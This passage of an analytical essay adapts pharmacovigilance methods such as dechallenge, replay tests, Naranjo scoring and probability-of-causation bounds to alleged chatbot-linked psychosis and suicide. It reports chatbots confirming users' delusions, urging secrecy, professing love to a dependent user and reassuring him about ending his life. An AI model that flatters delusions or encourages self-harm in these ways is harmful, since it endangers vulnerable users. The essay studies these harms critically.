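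The Danish student, by contrast, improved without stopping. He kept writing to ChatGPT on the ward, and it kept confirming his delusions, but they became less intense over five days. He also had much less treatment than Ms. A. Staff gave him one injection of lorazepam, a sedative, against his will, and he never took the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed at discharge. The Naranjo scale gives no points for or against the chatbot, since he had not stopped using it. But an illness easing while the exposure continues is some evidence that the exposure was not the cause.

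The strength of that evidence depends partly on how much he had really improved. He later said that he was still psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out. His delusions were gone three weeks after he left, but the published account does not cover his use of ChatGPT during those weeks. If he had stopped using it by then, the recovery would fit a delayed dechallenge. His log could show whether he had stopped, and whether he wrote less on the ward than at home.

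A harm can also continue after its cause has stopped acting. Someone who catches a cold on a train will not get well by getting off, and may recover while still on board if the journey is long enough. The student's improvement on the ward is therefore evidence against ChatGPT having kept him ill, but much weaker evidence about whether it made him ill in the first place.

When people stop on their own, they may have stopped because they were recovering, as with the manic patient's showers. An assessor can check whether the last grandiose or desperate message in the log came before or after use began to fall. A sudden stop for an unrelated reason, such as a broken phone, would be better evidence than a gradual decline.

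### Losing an account

When a company closes a user's account, the date is recorded and the user did not choose it. The date may still be related to the illness, because alarming messages may have led the company to close the account.

Edelson PC's lawsuit *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) describes such an interruption. A woman alleges that GPT-4o fed the delusions of her former boyfriend, who stalked her. OpenAI deactivated his account on 28 August 2025 for activity it classed as "Mass Casualty Weapons", rejected his appeal the same day and restored his access the next day. Because a delusion can take weeks to fade, a break of about a day is far too short to serve as a dechallenge.

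Restoring the man's account also did more than resume the earlier exposure. OpenAI told him that it had deactivated the account incorrectly, and Doe alleges that this reinforced his belief that he was right and everyone else was wrong. He soon wrote to the company that his situation was "a matter of life or death". That message could have resulted from the renewed conversations, the interruption, the apology or an illness that was already severe. Doe does not have his chat logs, so her allegations about the conversations rely on documents he sent her, his descriptions and changes in his behaviour.

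His arrest in January 2026 may have given him a longer break from chatbots. Evaluators later found him unfit to stand trial. If he had no access to a chatbot in custody, his illness continued without the exposure at least until the evaluation. As with the Danish student, an assessor would learn more from this about what kept him ill than about what started the illness.

A ban may not end the exposure. AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the second account only after police had named the shooter. An assessor who relied on the company's record of the ban would have dated the end of the exposure too early. A user can also move to another company's chatbot, so the assessor should check the person's devices before counting a ban as a dechallenge.

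### Turning memory off

Some chatbots store details about a user and draw on them in later conversations. Turning this memory off removes only that part of the exposure. If someone's delusions fade afterward, the stored details may have helped sustain them.

Memory is also part of a lawsuit over the death of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado. According to Futurism's *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o* (2026), his mother, Stephanie Gray, alleges that GPT-4o's memory was one of the features that made it more dangerous, because it created "deeper intimacy". If she is right, turning memory off should make the chatbot feel less intimate and lessen any harm that depended on the intimacy.

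Several things can spoil this test. The user can retype the details or reopen an old conversation that contains them. Custom instructions, such as a name and a role for the chatbot, may remain. The user also still remembers what the chatbot wrote. Someone who turns memory off has usually also become suspicious of the chatbot or agreed to a relative's request, and either change could help them even if turning off memory did not.

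Stored memory also affects any later rechallenge, because a person who returns after two weeks to an account with its memory intact does not start afresh. The semaglutide patient still had about a quarter of the earlier drug exposure after two weeks, but stored memory may not fade at all. A new account would start without that memory, though the person would still remember the earlier conversations.

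### A forced change of model

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). The removal has an advantage over the other substitutes because its date had nothing to do with any one user's health, so neither recovery nor relapse can explain why the exposure changed when it did.

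However, the change replaced one chatbot with another, so it did not end exposure to chatbots. Improvement afterwards would suggest that the harm came from something particular to GPT-4o, such as its flattery. If the person did not improve, both models might still have been harmful, or the harm might have come from long hours of use with any chatbot. The assessor would also need to check that the person's sleep, medicines and circumstances did not change around that date.

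For many users the change was also brief, because OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back after protests. In *OpenAI Bringing Back More Parasocial Version of ChatGPT*, Al-Sibai quotes a user who said they had "lost my only friend overnight".

### Returning to an older model

Users who went from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and back had something like a dechallenge and a rechallenge. Gordon was one of them, according to his mother's complaint. The following account of his conversations is all allegation, though the complaint includes transcripts, and Futurism has read the longest one.

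Gordon had used ChatGPT without apparent trouble before GPT-4o appeared in May 2024. By the end of that year, he was confiding in it and calling it Juniper. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, frustrated him. On 12 August he greeted "the old model Juniper" and said he felt he had lost something during the break. The chatbot replied that it had felt the break too and that the other version had not loved him the way it did. In October, a long conversation presented death as peaceful. He sent his last message on 28 October, and police found him dead on 2 November.

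A dechallenge is informative when the harm changes after the exposure stops, but nothing in the published allegations indicates that Gordon was less suicidal during the five days without GPT-4o. He seems to have been unhappy about losing it. His last message came 11 weeks after it returned, long enough for many other things to affect him. Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide* reports that he was struggling with the end of a long relationship, was in therapy and was taking medication.

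Death also cannot stop and recur, so an assessor would have to track something that can, as Rothschild and Locke did with akathisia. Gordon regularly saw a therapist and a psychiatrist, whose notes might record his mood and suicidal thoughts before 7 August, during the gap and after the return. The assessor could also count how often he mentioned death in the logs in each period. If such thoughts were rare before the gap, absent during it and frequent soon after, the case that GPT-4o contributed would be stronger, though five days is a very short period for comparison.

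The evidence most relevant to Gray's claim is what GPT-4o wrote in October. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*, it reassured the man that he need not be afraid of ending his existence. Gray's complaint also says OpenAI was reckless to bring back GPT-4o, which is an argument about fault. OpenAI called the death a "very tragic situation" and said it was reviewing the filings. A petition to coordinate ChatGPT cases includes Gray's lawsuit (Superior Court of California, 2026).

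### When the loss itself causes distress

Another difficulty, illustrated by the protests at GPT-4o's removal, is that someone who depends on a chatbot may feel worse when it goes away. An assessor who expects the harm to subside after stopping would then count the distress as evidence that the chatbot did not cause the harm, although the earlier conversations may have caused the dependence. Relief when the chatbot comes back would look like a benefit.

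Naranjo and colleagues' reversed tests for withdrawal reactions suit this situation, with a return to the chatbot replacing dechallenge. Gordon's reported relief on 12 August would fit a withdrawal reaction, but it would not show that GPT-4o had made him suicidal, which is a different harm and must be assessed separately.

It is unclear how common or serious such distress is. Fortune (2026) describes a small group of users who begged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, not to retire GPT-4o in 2026, and thousands of messages about the model sent during a live interview with him. These messages are evidence of attachment and anger, but they do not measure illness, and the people who post them are unlikely to be typical users. Still, if someone is already suicidal, a doctor would have reason to plan a pause carefully and arrange other company instead of removing the chatbot without warning.

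### The replay test

An assessor cannot ethically put a harmed person through the same conversation again, but can run a replay test. The assessor feeds the recorded inputs to the system again, first unchanged and then with one thing altered. Aronson and Hauben liken photopatch testing, a drug test with a similar purpose, to recreating a crime scene. Doctors put a suspected drug on the skin and shine ultraviolet light on it, with comparison patches that lack the drug or the light.

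A replay test has five steps.

1. The assessor collects everything the system received, including the system prompt, stored memories, uploaded files and settings, as well as the user's messages.
2. The assessor obtains the same version of the model. OpenAI may still have a model that it has removed from ChatGPT, but an outsider would need its cooperation.
3. The assessor runs the unchanged inputs many times, because the same model can answer differently each time. If nothing like the recorded reply ever appears, some of the original inputs are probably missing.
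4. The assessor changes one thing, such as the memory, the system prompt or the model version, and runs the inputs the same number of times.
5. People who do not know which version produced each reply sort the replies by criteria written beforehand.

Suppose an assessor wants to know why ChatGPT urged the Danish student to keep his thoughts from people who did not understand him. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

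| Inputs | Replies urging secrecy, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 64 |
| Stored memories removed | 58 |
| Diary removed | 12 |

Removing the diary reduces the rate from 32% to 6%, so the diary clearly affected the reply. Removing the memories reduces it only to 29%. With 200 runs each, the margin of error on that difference is about 9 percentage points, so the memories may have made no difference. If the assessor had changed several things at once, the assessor could not have told which one mattered.

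Even if none of 200 replies urged secrecy, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. A heavy user may receive thousands of replies, and at a rate of 1%, about ten of every 1,000 received in similar circumstances would urge secrecy.

An assessor can repeat a replay as often as the budget allows, which is an advantage over a drug rechallenge. Repeating it makes no one ill, and if the assessor resets the system between runs, nothing carries over from one to the next. But unlike a photopatch test, which includes the patient's own skin, a replay includes only the system. It can show what the system would have written, but not what the person would have done after reading it.

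In a simple model, the student's chance of avoiding a particular harm if he had not uploaded his diary is the product of two probabilities. The first is the chance that the system would have written something other than advice to keep quiet, which is 94% in the invented figures. The second is the chance that a different reply would have led him to act differently enough to avoid the harm. A replay cannot measure the second probability, so on its own it shows only that his chance of avoiding the harm would have been between 0 and 94%.

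In a long conversation, each message from the user depends on earlier replies. If the assessor changes the chatbot's fifth reply, the user's recorded sixth message may respond to something the chatbot no longer wrote. One solution is to test each reply separately, always giving the system the real conversation up to that point. This keeps the inputs authentic but can understate the effect of a safer model. Mehta and colleagues found that chatbots that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep endorsing it, so a history full of the original model's endorsements may lead the safer model to continue them.

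The other solution is to let the conversation take a new course, with a second language model playing the user. The assessor then has to assume how this person would have responded to being contradicted. Some people would have argued, others would have gone to bed, and others would have opened a different chatbot. Running many simulated users with different reactions can show how much the result depends on that assumption, but it cannot show which reaction was the real person's. (Replay is easier for an automated decision about someone, such as a refused loan, where the person writes nothing back.)

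#### The bromide question as a small replay

Eichenberger and colleagues did a rudimentary replay by asking ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. They described only one reply and had no comparison.

A fuller test would ask both 3.5 and 4.0 several versions of the question, perhaps 100 times each. Some versions would mention only chemistry, and others would say that the person wanted a substitute for table salt. If the models mentioned bromide without a warning only when the question left out food, the man probably either left it out too or misremembered the answer. If they also did so when the question mentioned food, his account would be more credible.

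Neither result would establish that he would have kept eating salt after a different answer. He had decided to remove chloride from his diet before he asked. A clear warning might have stopped him, or he might have found bromide on another website. His own account of what he would have done is relevant, but he would be giving it after learning how badly the experiment ended.

### Exposing a person again on purpose

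*Correlation versus Causation*, a study of the painkiller flupirtine and liver damage, states that doctors should attempt deliberate rechallenge only if the patient needs the drug for a serious disease and has no alternative. A chatbot will hardly ever meet that condition. Sending someone who has been psychotic or suicidal back into the same kind of conversation just to test a causal claim would be indefensible.

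However, people often restart the exposure on their own. Of 226 people with liver reactions in the flupirtine study, 15 took the drug again, mostly without medical supervision. Researchers knew the outcome for 14 of them, and in 13 the symptoms came back or got worse. That proportion may be too high, because someone who restarts a drug without trouble has less reason to tell a doctor. The same bias would affect reports about chatbots. Ms. A's return to ChatGPT became part of a case report because she relapsed, and psychiatrists are less likely to hear about patients who went back and stayed well.

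Milder harms might allow a proper trial in one person. Aronson says such trials require a reaction that is clearly measurable and reversible in a fairly short time, and a suitable placebo. Lost sleep could meet the first two conditions. A consenting adult with no history of psychosis or suicidal thoughts might use one version of a chatbot for some weeks and another for others, in random order, while a watch records sleep. No inert conversation exists to serve as a placebo, so the trial would compare two active versions. The user might also recognise the versions by their style, and expectations could then affect the results.

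For more serious harms, doctors can prepare for a patient to resume use without encouraging it. A psychiatrist whose patient intends to use a chatbot again can first record the patient's sleep, mood, medicines and any remaining delusions, and agree with the patient on which early signs should lead them to stop. If the patient saves the new conversations and changes nothing else that week, even a partial return of symptoms would be more informative than Ms. A's relapse.

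## From population evidence to a probability in one case

A chatbot user's relapse could be a coincidence, however carefully a psychiatrist records it. The probability of coincidence depends on how often the same harm happens without a chatbot. For suicide, published figures are good enough for a rough calculation.

### Deaths that follow ChatGPT use by chance

OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. About 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, according to WHO data cited by Fortune (2025). In a world of about 8.2 billion people, that is 8.8 deaths per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT users have the same rate as everyone else, the sum is:

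1,200,000,000 × 8.8 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 105,000 deaths a year

This comes to about 2,000 deaths a week among people who had used ChatGPT in the previous seven days, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Sam Altman made a similar estimate in a 2025 interview. He took a figure of 15,000 suicides a week and supposed that 10% of the people who died used ChatGPT, which gives 1,500.

The calculation treats each user in OpenAI's count as a different person, but Radar Digital reports that people with several accounts or devices can appear more than once. If a quarter of the count were duplicates, the result would drop to about 1,500 a week. The calculation also assumes that users have the same suicide risk as the world population, although they differ in age and country, and that people use ChatGPT as much as usual in the last week of their lives. Errors in those two assumptions could make the result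 too high or too low, but no plausible correction would bring it close to zero.

Most of these deaths would not become news stories about AI, because the person's last conversation with the AI would have been about something ordinary, such as homework or a recipe. Conversations about suicide are much rarer. Platformer reports OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, or 0.15%, had conversations that indicated plans to harm themselves. The same share of 1.2 billion users is 1.8 million people. At the general suicide rate, only about three of them would die by suicide in a given week.

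The real number is surely much higher, because people planning suicide are at far greater risk than others. Pure chance is therefore a poor explanation for a death like Luca Walker's, which came soon after a conversation about suicide. But a base rate for the whole population cannot show whether he had already decided to die before that conversation.

### What trials can show

To establish general causation, researchers have to compare people who had the exposure with similar people who did not. Random assignment is the most reliable way to make the groups similar. Researchers have run several randomised trials of chatbots, but these trials measured loneliness and well-being, not psychosis or suicide.

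In the largest of these, a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

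Participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned a duration, so that result may have arisen because lonely people talked more. Because every group used a chatbot, the small average fall in loneliness over the four weeks could be due to holidays or the season, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Random assignment supports comparisons between formats and topics. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier, though less dependent, than people who could talk about anything. Even these comparisons are imperfect, since the analysis adjusted for minutes of use, which the assigned format had changed. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial is a poor guide to what happens when someone stays up all night with a chatbot, as Ms. A did.

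A newer trial is closer to a dechallenge of a whole group. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used software to block more than thirty of these assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. That group also reported more in-person contact, but the trial found no significant effect on their emotional state or wider well-being.

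This is reasonable evidence that everyday AI use makes some people slightly lonelier. But participants knew whether they had given up AI, and expecting to feel better may have affected their answers. A follow-up two weeks later found a somewhat larger difference, although only 442 of the 625 responded. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so few had used AI in the way described in the published cases of psychosis.

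Other trials had different results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. Loneliness did not differ overall between the two groups. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster over a semester among people who used an AI mental health tool than among people who did not. The effect probably depends on the product, the user and what the chatbot replaces.

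None of these trials was large enough to detect a change in a rare illness. Suppose 3 in every 1,000 chatbot users become psychotic in a year, compared with 2 in every 1,000 similar people who don't use chatbots. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group and a year of follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

### What patient records and chatbot tests can show

Rare illnesses are easier to find in hospital records. Researchers at Aarhus University searched the notes of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The terms appeared in the notes of 126 patients. Chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences for 38 of them, and 11 of those cases involved delusions. Thirty-two patients appeared to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

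Aarhus University's *New research* states that the study does not document a direct causal relationship. But the OECD monitor's note on the same study, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), says that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The note on Luca Walker makes the same leap to causation, but about one person instead of a group of patients.

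Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 Vanderbilt patients in mental health care and found 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. The Danish figure is 0.07% for all harms but 0.02% for delusions, so the two studies roughly agree when they count similar things. Both counts depend on what staff asked and wrote down, so many cases may be missing.

Bergson and colleagues also see support for their figure in OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the two numbers are not comparable. Their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of users who show these signs in a single week, whether or not the chatbot had made them worse.

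Neither set of records gives a relative risk, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. To calculate it, researchers would need to know how many patients used chatbots without harm and how many similar patients became worse without using them. The dates of the interactions don't establish a relative risk either. Of the 28 Vanderbilt interactions, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but during those two years chatbots also became more popular and doctors became more likely to ask about them. Everyone who contributed logs to Moore and colleagues had reported harm, so those logs also don't show how many people used chatbots without harm.

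Another approach is to test the chatbot instead of observing users. NEI's *Chatbots Reinforce Users’ Psychotic Ideations* summarises an experiment by Elaine Shen and colleagues, who wrote 79 messages typical of someone with psychotic symptoms and paired each with a similar ordinary message. They sent every message once to each of three versions of ChatGPT and received 474 replies. Clinicians rated how appropriate each reply was without knowing which version had produced it.

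| Version | Odds ratio for a less appropriate reply |
|---|---|
| Free version | 43.37 |
| GPT-4o | 14.15 |
| GPT-5 Auto | 9.08 |

Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes the last figure as "nine times the rate", but the figure compares odds, not rates. If 10% of ordinary messages got a poor reply, the odds would be 1 to 9. Nine times those odds is 1 to 1, or 50%, which is only five times the original rate.

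The experiment is good evidence that these versions handled psychotic messages badly. It involved single messages and no patients, so it cannot show how often such replies make someone ill. The versions are also out of date, but *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer models on 677 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and the models still showed the behaviours associated with these spirals.

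*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that the evidence "cannot establish that chatbot interaction causes or exacerbates psychosis". That is a fair reading of the studies, although chatbots do not reliably challenge delusions, which strengthens the case that they contribute. The size of any effect is still unknown, and the probability that a chatbot contributed to one person's psychosis depends on it.

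### From a relative risk to a share of cases

Suppose researchers did measure the risk and found 3 cases of psychosis a year per 1,000 users and 2 per 1,000 similar non-users. The relative risk, RR, is 1.5. The excess fraction is the share of cases among exposed people that exceeds what one would expect without the exposure:

(RR − 1) / RR = (1.5 − 1) / 1.5 = 1/3

It is tempting to conclude that there is a one-in-three chance that the chatbot caused any particular user's psychosis. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, set out what else has to be true. They work with the probability of necessity, PN, which is the probability that a person who was exposed and harmed would have escaped the harm without the exposure. If *p*₁ is the risk with the exposure and *p*₀ the risk without it, and there is no confounding, then:

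max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁

With risks of 0.003 and 0.002, the lower bound is 0.001/0.003, or one third. The upper bound is 0.003/0.003, or 1. The data are therefore compatible with any probability from one third to 1.

The range is wide because a chatbot may protect some people while harming others. Each column below describes 1,000 users, of whom 3 become ill with the chatbot and 2 would have become ill without it.

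| | Nobody protected | One protected | Two protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill only with the chatbot | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ill either way | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ill only without the chatbot | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Well either way | 997 | 996 | 995 |
| Probability of necessity | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Even a perfect trial could not distinguish these columns, because the result would be the same for each: 3 cases in one group and 2 in the other. The excess fraction equals the probability of necessity only in the first column, where the chatbot protects nobody. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists often call it "no prevention". It is doubtful for chatbots, because some patients in the Danish records seemed to benefit from them.

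Confounding is a bigger problem because it can make even the lower bound too high. If people turn to chatbots when they are already becoming ill, users might have had 3 cases per 1,000 without any chatbot. The observed relative risk would still be 1.5, but the true lower bound would be 0.

#### Combining a trial with ordinary use

Tian and Pearl show that combining a trial with an observational study can reveal more than either does alone. Their invented example is a lawsuit over the death of a Mr. A, who chose to take a drug. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 people assigned the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 assigned no drug. The excess fraction is 12.5%, which favours the manufacturer.

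Outside the trial, half the patients choose the drug. Of every 2,000 patients, 2 of the 1,000 users and 28 of the 1,000 non-users die. Based on the trial, we would expect 28 deaths per 2,000 patients if nobody took the drug. The non-users account for all 28, so neither of the two users who died would have died without the drug. The probability of necessity is 1, so Mr. A's family is right.

Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they contrived the numbers, but the example is still a useful warning against applying a trial's average to someone who chose the exposure, as nearly all chatbot users do. The same calculation for chatbots and psychosis would require both a trial large enough to measure psychosis and good figures on ordinary users, and researchers have neither.

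*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that knowing more about the people can also narrow the range. In an invented example, chatbots lower the risk from 3 to 1 per 1,000 among people who live alone and raise it from 1 to 3 per 1,000 among people who live with others. If the groups are equally large, the overall risk is 2 per 1,000 with or without chatbots, and the lower bound is 0. For a patient who lives with others, the lower bound is two thirds. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes ways to tighten the bounds when researchers know only some of the causal connections.

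### Illnesses that come sooner

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins argue that the excess fraction should not be read as the probability of causation, even when there is no confounding and the exposure protects nobody. The excess fraction counts only the cases that would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. It leaves out people who would have become ill anyway but whose illness the exposure brought on sooner.

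The table shows three users who become psychotic in the same year and gives two possible accounts of what would have happened to them without the chatbot.

| | Became ill | Without the chatbot: first account | Without the chatbot: second account |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | March | Not that year | Not that year |
| Second user | May | May | October |
| Third user | August | August | December |

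In both accounts, there are three cases by the end of the year with the chatbot and two without it, so the excess fraction is one third. But the chatbot contributed to one illness in the first account and to all three in the second, because making a harm happen earlier counts as contributing to it. The correct probability that the chatbot contributed to a randomly chosen patient's illness could therefore be one third or 1.

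In the extreme case, if researchers followed people until everyone had died, even a deadly poison would have a relative risk of 1 and an excess fraction of 0. The probability of necessity has the same weakness if the outcome is "ill within the year", because it counts the second and third users as people who would have been ill anyway.

Recording when people become ill would help, but it would not fully determine the probability. If the second account were true, illness would tend to start later among non-users. However, researchers would see only the average delay, and different mixtures of affected and unaffected users could produce the same average. If there is no confounding, an assessor can therefore use the excess fraction as a minimum for the probability, but not as the probability itself. For the same reason, Tian and Pearl consider the courts' requirement of a doubled risk conservative.

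### From prior odds to one patient

All of these figures describe an average exposed patient. To take account of one person's details, probabilistic drug methods such as the Bayesian Adverse Reaction Diagnostic Instrument use this formula:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio for timing × likelihood ratio for other causes × likelihood ratio for withdrawal

The prior odds are the odds that the exposure contributed to the harm, before the assessor considers the details of the case. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if the exposure contributed, divided by its probability if it did not. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

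A hypothetical 24-year-old man became psychotic five weeks after he began using a chatbot heavily. He had also been using a lot of cannabis. He stopped using the chatbot and recovered within two weeks. If we use the invented risks of 3 and 2 per 1,000 and ignore protection and hastening, there is 1 extra case for every 2 that would have happened anyway, so the prior odds that the chatbot contributed are 1 to 2. The probabilities in the next table are also invented.

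| Finding | If the chatbot contributed | If it did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became ill within six weeks of starting heavy use | 60% | 12% | 5 |
| Was using a lot of cannabis | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Recovered within two weeks of stopping | 60% | 30% | 2 |

The 12% is roughly the share of a year that six weeks make up, on the assumption that an unrelated illness is equally likely to start in any week. The three ratios multiply to 5. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.5 by 5 gives posterior odds of 2.5, which is a probability of 2.5/3.5, or 71%.

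The timing figure probably favors the claim too much. If early psychosis makes people use chatbots more, many unrelated illnesses will also appear to begin soon after heavy use starts. Raising the 12% to 30% reduces the likelihood ratio for timing from 5 to 2, and the probability from 71% to 50%. If an assessor could show from the log that a work project, rather than the man's mood, led to his heavy use, they would have good reason to return to the higher ratio.

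The answer is even more sensitive to the prior:

| Prior probability | Result with a timing ratio of 5 | Result with a timing ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 36% | 18% |
| 33% | 71% | 50% |
| 50% | 83% | 67% |
| 67% | 91% | 80% |

Two assessors can agree on every detail of the case and still give it probabilities of 5% and 91%, because they disagree about how often chatbots cause psychosis. Neither could prove the other wrong with existing studies. A report would be more useful if it gave the combined likelihood ratio and the prior above which a contribution is more likely than not. That prior is about 17% for a combined ratio of 5 and about 33% for a ratio of 2.

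Choosing the prior also means choosing which patients count as similar. For example, if chatbots raised the risk from 20 to 30 per 1,000 among vulnerable people and from 1 to 3 per 1,000 among everyone else, the prior odds would be 1 to 2 for a vulnerable patient and 2 to 1 for anyone else. An assessor who uses a patient's medical history to choose the prior must not count that history again in a likelihood ratio.

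The findings can also overlap. If the man stopped using cannabis on the day he stopped using the chatbot, his recovery is weaker evidence that the chatbot contributed, so the ratio for withdrawal should be closer to 1. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one is estimated given the findings already included.

Chat logs add a kind of evidence that drug assessors don't have, but it can be weaker than it looks. Suppose the man's log contains replies that endorse his delusion. If chatbots endorse delusions for 90% of the patients they harm and for 75% of psychotic users whose illness they did not affect, such replies are only 1.2 times as likely if the chatbot harmed him as if it did not affect his illness. The test with 79 psychotic messages is relevant because the more readily a chatbot gives such replies to anyone, the weaker the evidence they provide about this man. A change in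 his beliefs or behaviour straight after a particular reply would be more informative.

Sometimes the assessor isn't sure that the exposure happened at all. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) corrects for this by multiplying the probability of causation by the probability that the person was exposed, given the harm. In the bromide case, only the patient saw ChatGPT's reply. If an assessor thought there was a 75% chance that it had suggested bromide, and a two-thirds chance that such a suggestion, if made, had contributed to the poisoning, the overall probability would be 50%.

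The Danish student's doctors fully agree with him that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT. If the details of a case multiply the odds that a chatbot caused the illness by 5, an assessor needs prior odds of 3.8 to 1 to be even 95% sure. Assuming no confounding, and that chatbots neither protect anyone nor bring on sooner an illness that would have happened anyway, heavy use would have to multiply the risk of becoming ill by 4.8 to justify those prior odds.

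## A graded scale for AI cases, worked through

Until someone measures how much heavy chatbot use multiplies the risk of psychosis, assessors of AI cases need a scale like those most drug assessors use, with fixed criteria and verdicts in words. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published one for harm from AI.

The closest proposal is *Digital Adverse Events*, a taxonomy of harms that follow the use of digital systems, especially chatbots. It classifies each case on five axes: the type of symptom or behaviour, the presumed mechanism, the severity, the user's vulnerability, and features of the system. For Ms. A, an assessor might record, in that order, delusions, encouragement by the chatbot, a hospital admission, sleep loss combined with stimulant use, and GPT-4o's tendency to flatter.

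A harm only has to be "temporally associated" with use of the system to count as a digital adverse event, a class the OECD's monitor doesn't have. Luca Walker's death would qualify because it followed his conversation with ChatGPT, and recording it would not imply that ChatGPT caused it. Drug-safety staff similarly distinguish an adverse event, which is any harm that follows a drug, from an adverse reaction, which they suspect the drug of causing. But the taxonomy has no axis for how likely the system is to have contributed. To fill in the presumed mechanism, an assessor also has to guess how the system caused the harm before judging whether it did.

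*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran et al., 2024) looks for AI equivalents of drug-safety methods, mainly for AI used in healthcare. As an equivalent of stopping and restarting a drug, it recommends reproducing the error under different conditions and running ablation studies, in which investigators remove or change one component at a time to find the one responsible. Like a replay test, these tests cover the system but not the person. The paper lists the WHO-UMC categories for drugs but does not propose a version for AI.

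Other recent work does the reverse and uses AI to assess whether drugs caused harm. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) describes four AI agents that apply the Naranjo scale to drug reports, and *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) has a similar aim. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities* reports that even clinical trials of digital mental health tools have no consensus framework for identifying and reporting adverse events.

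### Ms. A on the unaltered Naranjo scale

An assessor could still apply the ten Naranjo questions unchanged to an AI case, treating the chatbot as the drug. The table shows two scorings of Ms. A's first episode. One column counts her recovery in hospital as a true dechallenge and her relapse as a true rechallenge. The other discounts both because her sleep and medicines changed at the same time.

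| Question | Answer for ChatGPT | Credited | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Previous conclusive reports | No | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Event after exposure | Yes, within hours of a night of use | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Improvement on stopping | Delusions gone in seven days, but on antipsychotics | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Return on restarting | Delusions back within three months, but with short sleep and a stimulant | +2 | 0 |
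| 5. Alternative causes | Yes, lost sleep or the stimulant | −1 | −1 |
| 6. Return on placebo | Don't know, as no placebo exists | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Toxic concentration | Don't know, as there is nothing to measure | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Worse with a higher dose | Don't know, as her hours of use are unpublished | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Similar reaction before | No, she had never used a chatbot | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Objective evidence | Yes, hospital staff observed her condition | +1 | +1 |
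| Total | | 5 | 2 |
| Category | | Probable | Possible |

The lower total is easier to defend, given those other changes. Crediting only the recovery gives 3 points and crediting only the relapse gives 4, and both totals are still "possible". To reach "probable", an assessor has to credit both the recovery and the relapse, and also give the point for objective evidence. Psychosis has no visible rash or blood test to confirm it, so an assessor who did not accept the staff's observations as objective evidence would reach only 4.

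When the stimulant methylphenidate is scored separately, as Naranjo and colleagues recommend, it gets the same points as ChatGPT on nine of the questions. It gets 1 more for previous reports, because doctors already know that stimulants can cause psychosis. Its totals in the two columns are 6 and 3, each 1 point higher than ChatGPT's. The difference comes entirely from how long doctors have studied stimulants, not from anything about Ms. A. Methylphenidate's score would be no lower if she had taken it for years without trouble.

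### The Danish student on the same questions

There is no clear point at which the student stopped using ChatGPT, so his score depends on whether the strain he was under counts as an alternative cause.

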